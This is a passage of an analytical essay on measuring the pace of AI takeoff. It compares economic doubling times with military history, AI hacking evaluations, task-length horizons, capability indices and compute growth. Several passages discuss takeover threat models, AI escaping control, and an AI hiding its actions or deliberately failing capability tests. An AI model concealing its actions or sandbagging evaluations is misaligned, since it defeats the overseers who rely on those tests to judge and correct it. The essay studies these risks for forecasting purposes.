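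The precedent has other weaknesses. The ships that carried Europeans overseas came long before the steam engines that later raised output, so control and growth came from different technologies. That fits Kokotajlo's third step, but it doesn't show what happens when both come from the same one. Kokotajlo himself suggests that AI might correspond to the steam engine and the internet to the sailing ship, in which case the conquests have already happened. He also cites Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two years, as evidence that a modest advantage can grow quickly into control. But Cortés had many local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

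The outcome was probably not settled by 1700 either. China and India together had about half the world's people, and European powers governed only small parts of India and hardly any of China.

### Qing China and Britain in the 1840s

The First Opium War (1839–1842) is a clearer test of whether power follows total output. Britain defeated the Qing empire with a naval expedition sent from the other side of the world. In the peace treaty, China gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. Yet China's economy was much larger than Britain's. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated China's output in 1850 at about $247 billion in 1990 prices, compared with $63 billion for Britain.

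Most of China's output went to keeping 412 million people alive. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that GDP and population are misleading measures of power for this kind of reason. He proposes measuring net resources instead, meaning a country's assets minus its liabilities, and finds that this reveals weaknesses in countries such as China.

A simplified version of the idea subtracts only the cost of sustaining the population. Maddison's figures imply output of $600 a head in China and about $2,330 in Britain, which had 27 million people.

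| Assumed yearly cost of sustaining one person | China's remaining output | Britain's remaining output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $247 billion | $63 billion |
| $400 | $82 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 | $41 billion | $50 billion |

Subtracting these costs removes most or all of China's advantage. The result is uncertain, because a difference of $100 per person changes which country comes out ahead, and Maddison's figure for China is little more than an informed guess. Neither version predicts a victory as one-sided as Britain's. The Qing government collected little of the country's output in taxes, and Britain had steamships that could tow warships up Chinese rivers. In July 1842 British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and cut the canal route that carried grain to Beijing. Net resources are still a total, so they don't measure whether one side can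 reach the other's weakest point.

Net resources can also grow much faster than output. If a country produces $600 a head and needs $500 to sustain each person, raising output to $700 doubles what is left over but increases total output by only 17 percent, assuming a constant population. A doubling time for output would miss most of this change in a poor country. The two growth rates are much closer in a rich country, where people produce many times what they need to survive.

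The war is also relevant to the dispute about 1700. It took place before the acceleration in world output that Kokotajlo dates to about 1850, but British output had been growing by almost 2 percent a year since 1820, a doubling time of 37 years. Watching the leading country's output would have given better warning than watching the world total.

### When output decided the world wars

The best evidence that total output matters is that the side with the larger economy won both world wars. The table uses estimates from Harrison (1998), in *The Economics of World War II*, and Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*.

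| Comparison | Allied output for each unit on the other side |
|---|---|
| First World War, November 1914, with colonies | 3 |
| First World War, November 1914, great powers only | 2 |
| Second World War, great powers of 1942, prewar output | 2.4 |
| The same powers in 1941 | 2.0 |
| The same powers in 1944 | 3.3 |

These ratios did not decide the Second World War at once. Harrison divides the war into two periods. In the first, which lasted until late 1941 or early 1942, surprise, speed and fighting skill let Germany and Japan inflict overwhelming defeats on economically stronger opponents. The Axis failed to win decisively in this period because of military failures, not economic weakness. A war of attrition followed, in which the Allies could recover from mistakes and replace their losses. From 1942 to 1944 they produced at least two and a half times as much as the Axis in every broad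 category of ground and air weapons, and five times as many tanks.

Germany's 1914 plan similarly called for victory in the west within six weeks. Broadberry and Harrison write that if it had succeeded, economic factors would never have had time to take effect.

Total output matters more the longer a war lasts. Suppose an attacker starts with 100 units of military force and adds 10 a month, while the defender starts with 60 and adds 25. Ignoring losses, the defender catches up in a little under three months. An attacker who can win in two months can ignore the defender's larger economy, but one who needs a year probably loses. If AI shortens attacks more than it shortens the time it takes to build factories, total output will matter less.

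The historian Richard Overy objected that Harrison's earlier work left no room for morale, politics, technology and organization. Broadberry and Harrison reply that these factors depended largely on the course of the war. A side that suffered a setback reorganized and tried harder, and usually recovered if it had the resources. A shortage of resources was the only problem it could not overcome. Their argument holds only if the losing side has time to recover, which a decisive strategic advantage might not allow.

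Even in the long wars, some kinds of output counted much more than others. In 1913 Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, produced about as much as Britain with eight times as many people. Most of the colonies' output went to subsistence, was far from the fighting and was hard for the government to direct. Harrison also finds that poor economies of any size tended to collapse under massive attack, because farmers stopped supplying the cities once industry had little to sell them, though the Soviet Union was a major exception. This evidence agrees with Beckley's emphasis on net resources, but total size still played a large role.

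The world wars are better evidence for output as a measure of power than for the doubling time. The outcome depended on how much each coalition produced, which the growth rate of gross world product doesn't show. The fastest growth was also partly an effect of the war. US output almost doubled from 1938 to 1944, growing about 12 percent a year, as the country mobilized. An observer waiting for American growth to accelerate would have seen it only after the struggle for control had begun.

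The outcome also depended on who joined which side. Before the Second World War, Britain, France and their empires had only 1.4 times the output of Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies. The Allies' larger advantage came from the entry of the United States and the Soviet Union. Two wars are also a small sample, and both lasted for years, so they provide little evidence about a contest that one side could finish in weeks.

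### AI and hacking in 2026

Hacking is one strategically important ability that has recently grown much faster than the economy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own 80 percent of the time, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, a rate that would multiply the length nearly sixfold in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a faster trend.

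At 3 percent annual growth, world output rises by about 1.2 percent in 4.7 months. The two rates are hard to compare, because doubling the task length doesn't mean doubling the damage a hacker could do. Hacking ability has outpaced world output, but not obviously the output of the AI sector, which is still a very small part of the total. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI also grew nearly sixfold in a year.

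The exact trend is uncertain. Only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and experts have rarely attempted these under timed conditions. The newest models complete almost all of them, so the test can no longer measure the limit of their ability. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do. A revised version of Mythos Preview did better than the version AISI had tested before, so a model can become noticeably more capable without a new public release.

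AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. The revised Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It beat a second network, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI cautions that the results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems in the real world.

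This ability is not yet a strategic advantage. Some defenders already report that recent models help them find many more weaknesses. Rivals also catch up. Open-weight models, for example, are only a short time behind the leading models at hacking. A country that led in this ability would therefore have to use it quickly, before its targets fixed their systems or other countries gained the same tools.

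Breaking into a network also doesn't give an attacker control of a country. An attacker who shut down a rival's power grid or military communications for a week would need to achieve something lasting in that week, such as seizing territory or destroying weapons. If the rival recovered and fought back, both sides would have to replace equipment and supply their forces, so the size of their economies would matter again, as it did after 1941.

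## What the doubling time still tells us and what could be measured beside it

Total output has its uses, even if it may matter little in a contest that ends within weeks. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, uses GDP to measure AI's impact in his *Takeoff speeds report* because it correlates with military power, technological progress and civilization's total productive capacity. Without very advanced AI or one of a few other breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology, he expects growth to stay steady or slow down. If growth accelerated with no other apparent cause, he would attribute most of the acceleration to AI.

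### The case for output

Total output covers every industry, so nobody has to guess in advance where AI will matter. A programming test would miss major advances in farming. Total output also reflects side effects, so if builders switch from building offices and shops to building data centers, it grows by less than the spending on data centers suggests.

Output is also hard to fake. A government might exaggerate its growth by a percentage point or two, but it would struggle to invent a doubling. A developer can raise a model's test scores by training it on similar questions, but no equally simple method works for an economy, because both the buyer and the seller keep records of a sale, and those records can be compared. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion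 of exports, a mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Output data go back far enough to allow comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, whereas tests of AI models cover only a few years. Davidson used Roodman's data to calculate the ratio between each doubling time of world output and the next. The doublings that ended in 1820, 1870 and 1913 took 223, 83 and 33 years, and each was between 2.4 and 2.7 times as fast as the one before. None of the five doublings since then was even twice as fast as the one before. Davidson calls a takeoff fast if the ratio is four or more and slow if it is two or less, so the Industrial Revolution falls in between.

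The ratio determines how much warning we get from output. The next table starts at the end of a 24-year doubling, which is close to the present doubling time.

| Ratio between successive doublings | Doubling times that follow | Time until the first doubling of under a year begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years, then 9 months | 22.5 years |
| 4 | 6 and 1.5 years, then 4.5 months | 7.5 years |
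| 8 | 3 years, then 4.5 months | 3 years |

Davidson's best guess is that the ratio will be three or four for a couple of doublings and then settle slightly below two. But he puts the chance of a ratio above eight at more than 20 percent.

Finally, output shows whether a technology has changed production at scale, which test scores cannot establish. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that six models had been tried on real tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two that led its index of general ability. If AI could do such work reliably and firms used it widely, output would eventually reflect that. A steady doubling time is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed production, though it does not show what AI could do.

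### Whether output would give any warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless developers learn to control it, and he thinks economic output may give no warning. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulators would keep weaker systems from affecting the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine already took only a day, so a faster design tool would hardly get it to patients sooner.

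He also argued that small differences in ability can have very large effects. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of them could act at once. The weaker system would therefore not cause a smaller version of the same disaster first. Hiding is also a problem for tests of ability, because an AI hiding its abilities could deliberately fail them.

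Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. He expected AI to have a larger economic effect by then because people are trying to make it economically useful and to keep it from taking over. He also thought AI would need to be able to do at least 60 percent of cognitive tasks to disempower humanity, whereas $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating only about 6 percent.

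Even an effect of $3 trillion might be hard to see in the doubling time. In a world economy of $100 trillion that otherwise grows by 3 percent a year, it would cut the doubling time from 23 years to 12 if it all came in one year, but only to about 20 years if it were spread over five. That is roughly what the doubling time was between 2000 and 2019.

### Half of world output as an upper bound

The reader who doubted the economic doubling time still thought economic power was useful to measure. An AI that controlled resources equal to more than half of world output could probably take over by military force alone, without relying on unproven methods of persuasion or special weaknesses in human institutions. Taking control therefore probably requires no greater advantage than that, and the point of no return would come earlier. A forecaster could estimate when an actor might reach half of world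 output, then move that date earlier depending on how many shortcuts to control seem possible.

The idea came from Ajeya Cotra's AI forecasts, which use biological systems as reference points for how much computing power advanced AI might need. The reader also wanted a lower bound on the advantage needed. No one has ever taken over the world by persuasion, so that must take more skill than anyone has had. But some people have come relatively close, so the extra skill needed may not be great.

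The upper bound concerns an actor's share of output, which the doubling time does not measure. If every country grew ten times as fast, the doubling time would fall sharply without bringing any country closer to half of world output. But if one country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent, it reaches half in 4.7 years. By then world output has grown by only 72 percent, so it has not doubled within four years, as Christiano's test requires.

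A company might not gain control even if it produced half of world output. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing 5.6-fold a year and all of it counted as output, it would match the output of the rest of the world in about four years. Even then, governments could tax the companies, regulate them or seize their data centers.

Half of world output might not be enough for a country either. Before the Second World War, Britain, France and their empires produced about 58 percent of the two sides' combined output, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks. Nuclear weapons could also let a country with a much smaller economy deter an attack. The bound is more convincing if the actor has time to turn its output into military force and its opponents cannot retaliate with catastrophic weapons.

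Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could forecast world output accurately enough for this method, because output depends on what AI will be able to do. He had no good replacement for GDP in mind, but he suggested listing the skills, and combinations of skills, that could lead to a point of no return if one faction or AI systems in general had enough of them relative to everyone else. Researchers could then look for a metric for each skill.

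Hacking already has such a metric. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled every few months. To measure hacking ability relative to everyone else, researchers would also have to test defenders. Combinations of skills are harder to cover because even eight skills form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Skills that are each modest might be dangerous in combination.

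### Task length and general ability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons using more than a hundred software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. A GPT-5 agent had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

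In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model twice as capable might therefore get a similar score, so the measure is now least informative for the most capable models.

The trend also depends on which tasks METR uses. When it introduced a larger set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR 2026). The models had not changed, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made past progress look faster.

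*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. If so, the recent doubling time partly reflects a shift in spending that developers cannot repeat indefinitely.

An eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the time estimates assume someone as unfamiliar with the project as a new hire. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

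The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more subjects. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates a model's general ability to its expected score. It infers each test's difficulty from the results of models that took several tests, so old and new models can share one scale even if no single test suits both. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points. It scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where another model was ahead.

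The index has no meaningful doubling time because its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the same test results would have shown a rise of 32 percent from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra instead of 11 percent.

Changes in the index's pace are still informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the method behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations that might result from automated AI research. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, five points take about 130 days, which is almost exactly the time horizon's doubling time. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the conversion came from comparing the two measures.

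A model that excels in only one field may score low overall on the index. The leading models failed at Epoch AI's own work, which also shows that general ability on tests can differ from usefulness in a job.

### Automated research and computing capacity

Figures on AI research inside the leading companies come closer to measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If the trend continued for a year, use would grow about 4,100-fold. A bill of $1 million a month would rise to $4.1 billion, more than OpenAI's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

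This measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make discoveries. They might run many agents on the same problem or use them for work that hardly affects progress. Productivity surveys come closer to measuring the speedup, but Anthropic's engineers may have overestimated when they said AI made them four times as productive. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate to investors and to play down dangerous progress to regulators.

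The share of research tasks that AI performs would be a better measure, but it also needs careful interpretation, because a graph of the share can look almost flat while the highest possible research output rises greatly. In the earlier model of research with scarce human labor, raising the share from 90 to 99 percent raises that maximum from 100 to 10,000 times what people could produce alone.

Computing capacity is easier to count because chips are physical goods that a few companies design and sell. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the faster growth of 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow toward that rate.

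Capacity has grown faster at the leading companies and sites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The growth rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for basic 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

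Computing capacity limits what AI can do but does not show what developers achieve with it, because a software breakthrough could make existing chips much more useful without changing measured capacity. Capacity gives some idea of which countries could run the most AI. Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

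### Why the doubling times differ

The table converts these trends into doubling times and compares them with world output.

| Measure | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 3% | 23 years |
| AI computing power added each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total AI computing power | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power used to train leading models | 5-fold | 5 months |
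| METR's time horizon, since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 4 months |
| Coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers | about 4,100-fold, if the recent pace lasted | 1 month |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points | not meaningful |

METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, about 65 times as fast as world output, but the economic value of AI may not grow at the same rate. If an AI system's value is proportional to its time horizon raised to the power k, that value doubles every 131/k days, which is 262 days if k is one half and 66 days if k is two. No one knows k, and it may change as tasks become longer.

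The boundary of about threefold growth in Christiano's four-year test concerns AI's output, so it does not apply to these measures either. The number of chips or the length of tasks could triple without AI's output tripling.

### Davidson's measure of takeoff

Davidson wanted to measure AI's capability across the whole economy without waiting for firms to use it. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. He weights each task by its share of what people earned from cognitive tasks in 2020.

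"Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting their work to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task requires both AI that can perform it and enough computers to replace everyone who does it. For example, an AI able to perform half of all tasks could not automate them if the world had only enough computing power to run one copy.

According to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Workers earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output, and 20 percent of their earnings is $10 trillion. Davidson considers the 20 percent figure fairly arbitrary. He thought AI might reach 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, while at 50 percent it might already have transformed the world. He believes that by the endpoint, AI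 could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

To estimate the time between these points, Davidson guesses how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by software quality) the better AI would need. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he thinks it could plausibly be anywhere from 10 times to 100 million times. If effective compute roughly triples each year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. A more detailed model gives 12 years if AI doesn't help with the work, and five if AI automates part of it. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the median is about three years.

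His personal estimates have the same median, with a 10 percent chance that the period will last less than about four months and a 10 percent chance that it will last more than 20 years. These estimates assume that enough computing power could have trained such AI even with the methods of 2020.

Davidson expected deployment to take longer. If AI does what its developers intend, he thought its use would take about ten years to grow from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks. Besides the usual delays in adopting new technology, workers may resist and people may hesitate to let machines make important decisions. But if AI escapes human control, its impact could grow faster than its capability, because it could override the restrictions that had held it back.

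Output may also lag because cognitive work cannot replace everything. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labor raises GDP only about fourfold until technology improves or the economy acquires more physical capital. His measure would still show progress in capability while a shortage of factories and machines held back output.

Fixed task weights avoid one of GDP's problems, since a task keeps its 2020 weight even if AI makes it almost free. But the weights become outdated as new kinds of work appear, much like the base-year prices that national statisticians abandoned.

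The measure's main weakness is that no one can observe it directly. Davidson inferred from AI revenue of between $10 billion and $100 billion a year that AI could automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. By the same method, the current revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI corresponds to about 0.2 percent. The earlier estimates of how much US workers use generative AI and how much faster it makes them imply that it was already saving about 1 percent of their working time in mid-2025. Neither figure includes tasks that AI could do but firms have not yet assigned to it, which are what Davidson wants to measure.

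Davidson's model also cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. The dangerous skills Kokotajlo lists would therefore need separate tests, even if someone could reliably measure the share of tasks AI could automate.

### Choosing a measure for each question

Output growth alone does not show whether people still earn a good living from work. If output doubles from $100 to $200 while workers' share falls from 60 to 25 percent, their total pay falls from $60 to $50. Hours, employment and wages are better measures of the demand for labor, especially if economists compare occupations that AI affects strongly with those it affects little.

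The time left to respond depends on how soon AI reaches a dangerous level and how long preparations take. The real danger level is unknown, but suppose people will need a new defense once AI can complete tasks that take an expert a month, or about 167 working hours. METR's horizon would have to double 3.4 times from 16 hours to reach that level, which would take about 15 months at 131 days per doubling. If the defense takes two years to build, it would be nine months late. World output would grow by less than 4 percent in those 15 months.

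| Question | Most suitable measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI changed production at scale? | Economic doubling time, using average growth over several years | It may respond years after AI becomes capable |
| Are living standards rising? | Real consumption per person, and surveys of how people value free and new goods | Price indexes handle new goods poorly |
| Is demand for human labor falling? | Hours, employment and wages in occupations with high and low exposure to AI | Other economic changes affect the same figures |
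| Is AI research speeding up? | Changes in the pace of the Capabilities Index, and direct tests of how much AI helps researchers | Test scores and companies' own reports can mislead |
| How is the military balance changing? | Output beyond subsistence for a long war, and tests of specific skills against real defenses for a short one | Secret abilities and untested combinations of skills |
| How much time is left to respond? | Davidson's measure and trends in dangerous skills, compared with the time needed to build defenses or pass laws | No one knows exactly which abilities would be decisive |
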